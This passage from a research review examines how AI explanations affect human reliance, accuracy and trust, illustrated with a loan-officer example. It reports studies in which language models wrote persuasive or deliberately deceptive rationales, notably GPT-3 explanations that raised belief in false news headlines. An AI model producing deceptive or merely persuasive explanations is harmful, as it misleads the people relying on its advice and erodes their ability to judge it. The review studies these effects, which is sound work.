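| Only the officer right | 14 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 79 | 94 |

The explanation raises his adoption of right advice from 50 to 75 percent but lowers his resistance to wrong advice from 71 to 36 percent. His accuracy rises by only one point, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would probably conclude that the explanation had very little effect.

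Both totals are below the AI's 80, so the bank would get more decisions right by following every recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, and neither 78 nor 79 meets that standard. The officer could reach 94 only if he could always tell whether he or the AI was right. If he could see no pattern in the AI's errors, his best option would be to follow it every time and score 80.

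Whether the extra point is worth having depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The explanation prevents six errors in which the officer would have ignored correct advice, and causes five in which he abandons a correct answer. It does more harm than good if abandoning a correct answer is more than 1.2 times as harmful as ignoring correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an AI that convinces someone to make a mistake and one that fails to prevent a mistake the person would have made anyway.

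This trade-off also occurs in real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was between 0.3 and 32.9 percent higher with explanations that included examples than with feature-based ones. Relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 percent lower than with no explanation. These ranges are wide, so the effects could be large or negligible.

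### Following the AI more, or at better moments

The officer may simply be following the AI more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. The officer and the AI disagree in 38 cases. He follows it in 16 (42 percent) without the explanation and in 27 (71 percent) with it. If he followed the AI whenever it was right and never when it was wrong, he would follow it in 24 (63 percent), so he goes from under-relying to over-relying.

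Guo and colleagues then calculate the highest score the person could have achieved by following the AI just as often, but choosing the best cases in which to follow it. If the officer followed it 16 times and it was right every time, he would score 56 + 16 + 14 = 86. If he followed it 27 times, at least three of those recommendations would have to be wrong, so his highest possible score would be 56 + 24 + 11 = 91.

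| | AI-only support | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | 94 | 94 |
| Best score at his reliance level | 86 | 91 |
| Actual score | 78 | 79 |
| Points lost by following the AI too rarely or too often | 8 | 3 |
| Points lost by following it in the wrong cases | 8 | 12 |

The explanation brought the officer closer to the right amount of reliance, but made him worse at choosing when to rely on the AI. The bank might get the same benefit by telling him how often the AI is right.

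Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. People had followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lost them few points. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The original researchers had blamed over-reliance, but according to the new analysis, lowering people's general trust in the AI would have helped very little, and what people needed was information about when it was likely to fail.

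A single score for appropriate reliance can hide how well people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against treating the higher score as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

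Schemmer and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. For a random half, the AI also used LIME to highlight the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6 percent without the highlighting and 38.9 percent with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9 percent without it and 69.5 percent with it, which is not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that people were not just following the AI more often. However, the margin of error allows for a fall of about 10 points in relative self-reliance, roughly as large as the gain in relative AI reliance.

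### What a study needs

To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare people who receive the AI's recommendation with an explanation to people who receive only the recommendation. In the meal experiment, people were right 46 percent of the time without AI, 68 percent with its recommendation and 74 percent with an explanation as well. Without the recommendation-only group, the whole 28-point gain could have been attributed to the explanation, although 22 points came with the recommendation alone. The group without AI is still necessary to show whether the AI helped at all. Researchers should also report the AI's accuracy on its own, which in this experiment was 75 percent, slightly higher than that of people with explanations.

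An experiment cannot fairly test whether people and AI do better together if the AI is much better than the participants at almost everything, because the participants then have little to add. Guo and colleagues found this problem in an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which even a perfectly rational person would have gained very little by combining her own judgement with the AI's.

To calculate the two reliance rates, researchers need each person's answer before showing them the advice, but asking for it may change what people do. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation. A bank whose software displays the recommendation immediately might therefore get worse results than a study that asks for an answer first. Researchers can check this by adding a group that sees the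 advice immediately and comparing the groups' final accuracy.

Participants also have to see enough wrong advice. With the officer's figures, someone answering 20 questions would get about four wrong recommendations and would have judged only three of those cases correctly on her own. Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, although their model was normally right 86 percent of the time. This improves the estimates of the two rates, but the overall accuracy no longer describes normal use. If half of the AI's recommendations to the loan officer were wrong and his rates stayed the same, the explanation would lower his score from about 68 to 59 instead of raising it by a point.

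Incentives matter because checking advice takes effort. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision. That gives people a reason to try, but it does not reproduce the pressure of signing a loan refusal. The payment should also reflect how serious each kind of error would be in the real task, because paying the same for every correct answer gives people no reason to take more care to avoid the more serious errors.

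Random assignment prevents differences between people or questions from looking like effects of the explanation. The researchers also need enough answers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the officer's rise from 78 to 79 percent, they would need about 26,000 answers in each group. About 230 would be enough to detect the change in either of his reliance rates. (Both figures treat every answer as independent, so a study that takes many answers from each person would need more.)

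Finally, before collecting data, researchers should register a plan that includes the main measure, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people. Otherwise, someone with the officer's results could accurately report a success because adoption rose, or a failure because resistance fell.

### How researchers measure reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments published between 2020 and 2025. Ten used the traditional definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two used a "dominance" approach, which also counts cases where the AI confirms a person's mistake or where someone abandons a right answer that the AI supported. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 20 asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. The reviewers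 excluded studies without an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so the field as a whole probably measures it less carefully than these studies do.

Even the same word can refer to different calculations. The review's appendix divides the number of right answers people abandoned by the number of disagreements, while other formulas use different denominators. The officer's behaviour gives three very different rates of over-reliance:

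| Formula for over-reliance | AI-only support | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed / all wrong advice | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Right answers abandoned / cases where only the officer was right | 4 of 14 (29%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Right answers abandoned / all disagreements | 4 of 38 (11%) | 9 of 38 (24%) |

A reader who compares 50 percent in one study with 11 percent in another could think that the second group was far more careful. Researchers can prevent this misreading by publishing the number of cases in each row of the 100-case table, so that anyone can calculate all three rates.

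The studies' samples and methods also limit the conclusions. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most measured reliance in a single session, although people may rely on a system differently after months of use.

Nearly all the tasks had a fixed right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer, and that people can adopt part of it. If a language model drafts a letter to the refused applicant and the officer keeps two of its three paragraphs, neither reliance rate applies until somebody decides which paragraphs he should have kept.

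## What experiments show about human judgement

On average, adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation makes people's decisions only slightly more accurate. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 research reports. In all of them, people chose between set options, as a loan officer does when approving or refusing an application, and the researchers counted the correct choices.

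Scores from different tasks are hard to compare. A gain of five points is small if some people score 40 percent and others 95, but large if nearly everyone scores between 68 and 72. Haag therefore converted each result into a standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The last column of the table uses an assumed standard deviation of 15 percentage points, chosen here for illustration.

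| Explained advice compared with | Participants | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 7.8 |
| AI-only support | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 1.4 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explained advice has about a 52.5 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person with AI-only support, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Against someone with no support, the chance is about 64 percent. The two rows draw on different sets of comparisons, so subtracting one from the other would not give the effect of the AI's recommendation. But they suggest that most of the benefit comes from the recommendation.

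### How far to trust the average

The true effect may be even smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a tool from medical research. A study could be rated as riskier for not describing how people were assigned to groups, for example, or for dropping participants after assignment. In the comparison with AI-only support, the effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies (not significant) and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and was no longer significant.

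Haag also compared three types of explanation with AI-only support. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactual ones. These differences were not significant, but the interval for counterfactual explanations runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be moderately harmful or moderately helpful.

The results are less contradictory than the field's reputation suggests. Chance explains only about half of the variation between the 68 comparisons with AI-only support. When Haag removed five unusual comparisons, the share that chance could not explain fell to 15 percent, and the effect hardly changed, at 0.10. Most of the experiments are therefore consistent with a small effect, but a few had very different results. A single experiment can easily miss an effect this small, because researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group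 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a standardised mean difference of 0.09.

To make the studies comparable, Haag had to leave many out:

- Studies that gave people explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one. The average therefore says little about whether a trainee would learn to assess loans better by reading explanations for a month.
- Studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice under one could affect the next.
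- Studies in which people predicted the AI's output instead of making their own decision.
- Studies whose results Haag could not express as right or wrong choices, such as estimates of a price.

None of the three types of explanation was a written rationale from a language model. Some of the AI-only groups saw the AI's confidence as well as its recommendation, which may have made explanations look less useful than they would have compared with a recommendation alone.

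An earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), reached a similar result. It found that explainable AI improved people's performance, but found no effect of explanations compared with the AI's predictions alone. Haag reports that its estimate for explanations was similarly small and suggests that it was not significant because the analysis included only nine articles. Some of those articles are also in Haag's analysis, so the two results are not independent.

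Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter standard in their review of 106 experiments, comparing people and AI together with the better of the two alone. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the combination did worse on average. This is compatible with Haag's result, because people can gain a lot from an AI and still do no better than the AI alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. People without AI solved 24.6 percent. Those with various kinds of AI support solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, but the AI's own answers were right 60 percent of the time.

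### Why the average is so small

Explanations often make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether the recommendations are right or wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* both cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations had this effect without improving what the person and the AI achieved together.

The effect on accuracy then depends on how often each of them is right when the other is wrong:

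change in accuracy = (cases in which only the AI is right × rise in adoption) − (cases in which only the person is right × rise in abandonment)

The loan officer in the earlier example sees 24 cases in every 100 in which only the AI is right, and 14 in which only he is right. If an explanation makes him 10 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer in both kinds of case, he gains 2.4 correct decisions per 100 cases and loses 1.4, a net gain of one. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a standardised mean difference of 0.07.

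An explanation that only persuades could therefore produce an effect about as large as Haag's small positive pooled average, so that average is not evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

The same persuasion does harm when the AI is less accurate. If the AI were right in only 50 cases out of 100, the officer were still right in 70, and their errors were unrelated, the explanation would lead him to make two fewer right decisions per 100 cases.

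In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The participants answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answers. About half of them also saw SHAP values for the car's features. The model was right 98 percent of the time on its test data, so the researchers altered its inputs until only half of its recommendations were right.

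On average, following the AI led people to correct 0.6 wrong answers and give up 1.0 right ones. The correlations in the paper imply that people who saw explanations corrected about 0.1 more wrong answers each and gave up about 0.3 more right ones. Both differences are too small to be statistically significant with 200 people.

The paper's main claims rest on a questionnaire that participants completed after the 12 cars. People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with giving up more right answers. When the researchers controlled for these two attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer right answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people to scrutinise the advice but also encourage them to defer to it.

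This could well be one reason why explanations have so little effect overall. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not the attitudes. People who had just followed the AI several times may have called it competent and responsible to justify what they had done.

People also treat some features of an explanation as signs that the advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged used-car prices. The AI combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications, and some participants could see both. When the two assessments agreed, participants who could see them followed the advice more, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them did not change people's decisions.

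Giving more weight to two sources that agree is usually sensible, and people had no way to know that it was useless here. A bank's explanation could mislead a loan officer in the same way. If it lists missed payments, a low credit score and a poor rating from another lender, the officer may count three reasons against the applicant, although the score and the rating could both be based on the missed payments.

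Haag offers a different account, based on the theory that people do better when the form of the information fits the task. In a medical image task by Herm (2023), explanations of why a model reached its output were associated with less mental effort and better performance. In an investment task by Bauer and colleagues (2023), such explanations changed how people weighed the information and sometimes made their decisions worse. The theory is plausible, but it can fit almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to predict which explanations suit a task before running the experiment.

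### Written rationales from language models

People find written rationales convincing, so it is especially important to test whether the rationales improve decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Martens and colleagues (2025) in which a language model turned SHAP values into stories. In 93 percent of cases, general users found the stories more convincing than the SHAP values alone. The stories also tended to greatly improve people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but they did not affect whether people's decisions agreed with the AI's.

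Marusich and colleagues tested whether rationales improved people's decisions. They showed 320 people facts about a school student or an adult, such as study time or education, along with a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. Participants decided whether the student would pass a course, or whether the adult's income was above a certain amount. A quarter of them saw no rationale for the prediction. The rest saw one that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

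Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral rationale than with the prediction alone. The researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness, but it levelled off with the most persuasive style, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language suspicious.

An exploratory analysis suggests why following the AI more often did not make people more accurate. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Adding a rationale increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as it increased how often they followed right ones. About 30 percent of people outscored the AI with the prediction alone or with a neutral rationale, compared with about 23 percent with the two persuasive styles,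 but this difference was not significant.

The experiment had only 80 people for each kind of support, far too few to rule out a gain of the size Haag found. It is still informative about reliance, because people followed the AI more even though they received immediate feedback, which few loan officers get.

These rationales all supported the answer the model had given. Deceptive rationales may be even more persuasive. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

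### The study behind a headline

AI systems that explain their reasoning may lead people to make worse decisions than systems that only give a recommendation, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), an article on the news site iStart. The article covers a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) first reported the experiment.

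In one experiment, 228 people, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real proposals for improving access to health care and decided whether each was good enough to go on to the next round. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI support, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, or that recommendation with a rationale.

People with AI support were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than people without it. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, which people could check against the facts, adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often they followed the recommendation. When the grounds were subjective, meaning they depended on opinion, people followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

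The researchers' conclusions about decision quality changed between versions of the paper. They measured quality against the judgement of an expert panel, since nobody could know which projects would succeed. In an abstract reposted by Ethical Psychology (2025), people made better decisions with AI recommendations than without AI, and adding rationales brought no further improvement. In the later version that Wright quotes, the recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. With rationales, people rejected more of the proposals that the panel would have kept.

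In both versions, the rationales increased compliance without improving on the plain recommendations. The claim that the rationales did harm depends on the later analysis. Wright also describes all 228 people as experienced evaluators, although 156 of them were community screeners whom the researchers classed as non-experts.

Lane and colleagues also recorded people's mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they were shown a rationale. A rationale might help people who are willing to check it. Alternatively, people who already doubted the recommendation might have clicked more because they were looking for reasons to overrule it.

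### Tasks in which explanations helped

Rationales helped a great deal when Cohen and colleagues replaced the visual puzzles with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which ask people to draw conclusions from a short written argument or set of conditions. Eighty people each answered ten questions with one of four kinds of support. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right 60 percent of the time.

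| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and a language model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

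The language model's rationale made people more accurate both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and people who read it did better than the AI alone. A rationale that only persuaded people would have made them more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. The expert explanations, from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, helped much less. Even with the language model's rationale, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

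In the visual puzzles, a language model's rationale brought no significant gain over the AI's answer alone. Cohen and colleagues also had 27 people solve puzzles in three stages. Accuracy was 37.0 percent at first, 49.8 percent after people saw the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

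One likely reason for the difference is that LSAT questions are written in words. A reader who sees in a rationale that a condition rules out an option can find that condition in the question and check. The rationale may also help her understand the question, even if she rejects its conclusion. In a visual puzzle, she has to match sentences about shapes and rows to the picture before she can check them.

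The LSAT result needs to be replicated because only 20 participants received each kind of support. The paper also reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's errors, so at least one of them is probably a mistake. ChatGPT-5 wrote the rationales for the LSAT and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles, so better rationales could explain part of the difference between the two tasks' results.

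Explanations can also help when people know something the AI does not, such as when a loan officer's file contains a letter about the applicant's hospital stay. In one experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, a working paper on lending decisions, explanations complemented participants' private information and made their decisions more accurate. Participants still undervalued the explanations because they did not think through how useful these would be when combined with what they already knew.

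In both cases, people could compare the explanation with the text of the question or their own information. People judging car prices or a stranger's income could see much the same facts as the AI, but had little way to tell whether it had weighed them correctly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research suggesting that how much people rely on an AI depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether they get an explanation. *Is That Clear?* cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Explanations may therefore help more when people can check them. This would fit the results, but the experiments differ in many other ways and did not test it.

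Accuracy can also be too narrow a measure of good judgement. In the main experiment of *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants used an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. Many of these decisions would count as mistakes if judged only by repayments, but the participants may have knowingly given up profit. When their own bonuses depended on repayment, participants still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations.

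## What experiments show about trust

Many organisations add explanations to an AI system because they expect people to trust it more. More trust helps those people only if the system deserves it. A loan officer will probably decide better if he trusts a system more because he has checked its reasons against his files, but he will probably sign more wrong refusals if he trusts it more only because its explanations read well.

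### A weak link between explainability and trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Explainability therefore accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in trust. If both follow a bell curve, someone whose system is in the top half for explainability has about a 56 percent chance of also being in the top half for trust, where 50 percent would mean no link.

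The results vary a lot between studies, and chance explains only about 22 percent of that variation. The spread that Atf and Lewis report implies a true correlation close to zero in some settings and almost 0.4 in others.

The correlation does not show that explanations caused the trust, because someone who likes a system may well rate it as both clear and trustworthy. The paper says it excluded qualitative studies, but describes 30 of its 90 studies as measuring trust through interviews and observation. It also calls the correlation "moderate" in the abstract but "weak" in the results, and "weak" is correct on the scale it uses.

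Some experiments have found a clear rise in trust when people receive explanations. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people used a program based on Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Their total score on a trust questionnaire was higher with explanations than at baseline, whether the explanations were rules, pictures or ordinary language. Familiarity with such systems was one of the scores that rose, so practice may account for part of the increase.

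### Reasons with nothing in them

An explanation can also persuade people without telling them anything. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues reported that people were more likely to agree to a request if it came with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one. They called such reasons "placebic", after the placebo. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Langer's team found that people notice when an explanation is missing but may be satisfied with an empty one, particularly if the request causes little inconvenience.

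A bank might explain a refusal by writing, "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria." This only repeats the decision. Someone who wanted a small overdraft might accept it, but someone who needs a loan to keep her house would probably reread it and notice that it gives no reason.

Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, describe two similar findings. In one, non-experts found bad explanations more satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, and rated the ones that did about as highly as good explanations without it. In the other, non-experts thought more highly of research when its summary included equations, although the equations made no sense there.

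None of these three experiments measured trust in a machine. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues on placebic explanations in intelligent systems as part of the evidence that poor explanations can change people's actions and beliefs.

However, people do not accept every explanation. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers of different accuracy, some with explanations that reflected how they worked and some with random ones. When the classifier was right 76 percent of the time, people's behaviour showed the most trust with the real explanations and the most mistrust with the random ones. People may recognise a random explanation as bad more easily than an empty one, because it can look plainly wrong.

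### When an explanation lowers trust

An explanation should lower trust if it exposes a fault, as the truthful explanations did in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment with a biased model. Atf and Lewis quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who argue that interpretable models can create distrust as well as trust, and that their purpose is to let users decide which is appropriate.

But explanations can lower trust in a system that works well. In the 2019 comparison of classifiers, adding an explanation reduced people's stated trust in a classifier that was right 97 percent of the time but made no difference to their trust in one that was right 3 percent of the time. The paper suggests that people expected humanlike reasoning, whereas the better explanations of the accurate classifier showed only statistical associations.

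It is hard to say whether those people were wrong to trust the classifier less. The newsgroup classifier was also accurate, but anyone who saw that it relied on the word "Posting" would have been right to doubt it.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of programs that choose actions based on stored beliefs, goals and plans. Full explanations lowered people's trust compared with no explanation, even though the system was trustworthy. Contrastive explanations, which give the reason a program did one thing rather than another, led to higher trust than full ones, although people did not consistently prefer them. The paper suggests that explanations may reduce trust if they are too long or complex. It also cites an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow recommendations, perhaps because people already knew the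 information in them.

A questionnaire that records only whether trust went up or down cannot show whether an explanation helped. The researcher also has to know how much trust the system deserved.

### An explanation as testimony

People's trust can depend more on who gives an explanation than on what it contains. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that showed their personal carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculations made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers, not a for-profit company, had built it.

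An explanation can also change what people think of its source. Tešić and Hahn tested this in five experiments with explanations of real events and phenomena, such as how the Black Death ended. In the later experiments, a character called Dave claims that the Black Death subsided mostly because of quarantines. Some participants read only this claim, while others also read his explanation that people avoided the infected, stayed at home or fled to the country. Participants then rated their confidence in the claim, Dave's reliability, or both, from 0 to 100.

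| Experiment | Participants | Confidence in the claim, without and with an explanation | Reliability of the source, without and with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no named source) | 130 | 58.9 → 70.0 | Not asked |
| 2 | 52 | 51.0 → 61.7 | 45.0 → 58.4 |
| 3 (each person rated only one) | 121 | 53.8 → 69.6 | 52.5 → 62.7 |

In the second experiment, perceived reliability accounted for about 90 percent of the link between the explanation and people's confidence in the claim. Once Tešić and Hahn controlled for perceived reliability, the explanation had no significant effect on confidence. The third experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had copied one rating into the other.

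People may have found the claim convincing and concluded that Dave was reliable because he had made it, so the 90 percent figure does not prove that the explanation worked by making Dave seem reliable. The third experiment shows some sign of this. Of the 30 people who rated the source of a claim about vaccines without seeing an explanation, 11 wrote that the claim matched what they already knew, and they gave the source an average rating of 86.

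The fourth and fifth experiments tested the effect of reliability directly by making the source either an expert or a novice. In the fifth, with 959 people, a good explanation raised confidence in an expert's claim from about 65 to 70 and in a novice's claim from 49 to about 60, so a novice who gave one was almost as convincing as an expert who didn't.

The sources in these experiments were people, not AI systems, and all the explanations were fairly good. Tešić and Hahn expect that poor explanations might lower confidence.

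### Why belief can rise too far

It is reasonable to treat good reasons as a sign of a competent source. A simple calculation shows when this goes wrong. Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant is as likely to default as to repay, and gives the system a 50 percent chance of being competent. He assumes that a competent system is right 90 percent of the time and that an incompetent one guesses. If the system predicts a default, the probability of a default becomes

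0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70 percent

Now suppose the prediction comes with fluent reasons. The officer assumes that a competent system produces such reasons 80 percent of the time and an incompetent one 20 percent. The probability that the system is competent rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 percent

and the probability of a default rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82 percent. He has not yet considered what the reasons say. If they cite missed payments he did not know about, his belief may rise further.

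The calculation is correct if his assumptions are. But the tests with planted cues showed that a language model can write fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. If an incompetent system produces fluent reasons as often as a competent one, those reasons are not evidence of competence, and he should have stayed at 70 percent. He added the other 12 points by applying a rule that may have worked well for him with people, who usually find it hard to explain a subject they don't understand.

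The same calculation fits Tešić and Hahn's finding that explanations add less when the source is an expert. If the officer starts out 90 percent sure that the system is competent, fluent reasons raise his belief in a default only from 86 to 89 percent. Explanations of this kind would therefore raise belief most in systems that people have little reason to trust.

### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

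Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI gives reasons for a wrong answer, in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. In a preregistered experiment, 589 Americans rated how true 20 news headlines seemed, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict of "true" or "false" and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw only the verdicts, and the rest also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an early language model.

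The 2024 version of the paper reports 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings, but these totals include people who rated trivia statements instead of headlines. The headline results come from 589 people, who gave 11,780 ratings.

One of the false headlines was that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said the organization was launching a national bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

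A wrong AI verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations, this added effect is good evidence that the explanations themselves misled people.

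Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is less convincing. They had not preregistered it, and honest explanations may have had less room to change people's ratings. If someone rates a true headline at 4.5, an honest explanation can raise that rating by only half a point, but a deceptive one can lower it by 3.5. The researchers suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is.

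### What protected people

Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the explanation's claims were true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid deceptive explanations than with valid ones, a difference about as large as the 0.32 points that explanations had added to belief. For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

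Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognise invalid arguments could help. They did not test such teaching, and it would not protect anyone from a valid argument with false premises. For example, the argument "She has missed three payments, and everyone who misses three payments defaults, so she will default" is valid. To reject it, a loan officer has to know that some people who miss three payments do not default.

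Several other things that might have protected people did not:

- People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly less affected by the deceptive explanations.
- People with less trust in AI were less affected by wrong verdicts, but the explanations added about as much to the effect for them as for everyone else.
- People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. They may have overrated their knowledge, which the researchers did not test.

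### Longer explanations

An explanation can inspire too much confidence even when nobody intends to deceive. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not the probability the model assigned to the answer. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had to judge mainly by the text.

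People who saw the models' normal explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Koch (2026), reviewing research on AI and people's self-assessment in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, adds that the extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

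For example, suppose short explanations leave a loan officer 65 percent confident in the system's correct refusals and 60 percent confident in its wrong ones, and longer explanations raise these figures to 80 and 75 percent. He is no better at telling correct refusals from wrong ones. But if he signs every refusal he is at least 70 percent confident in and checks the rest, he goes from checking all of them to signing all of them.

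The overestimate may be a different size in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, and the models, which are all now old, answered only 50 to 63 percent of them correctly. People who expected a language model to do better than that would have been too confident even before reading its explanations.

An explanation's wording can also make people's confidence more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues matched how certain the explanation sounded to the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch also cites an experiment by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people judge their own knowledge and decide what to delegate to the AI. He thinks explanations help in this way when they show how the model's reasoning differs from the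 person's.

### Whether some trust has to come first

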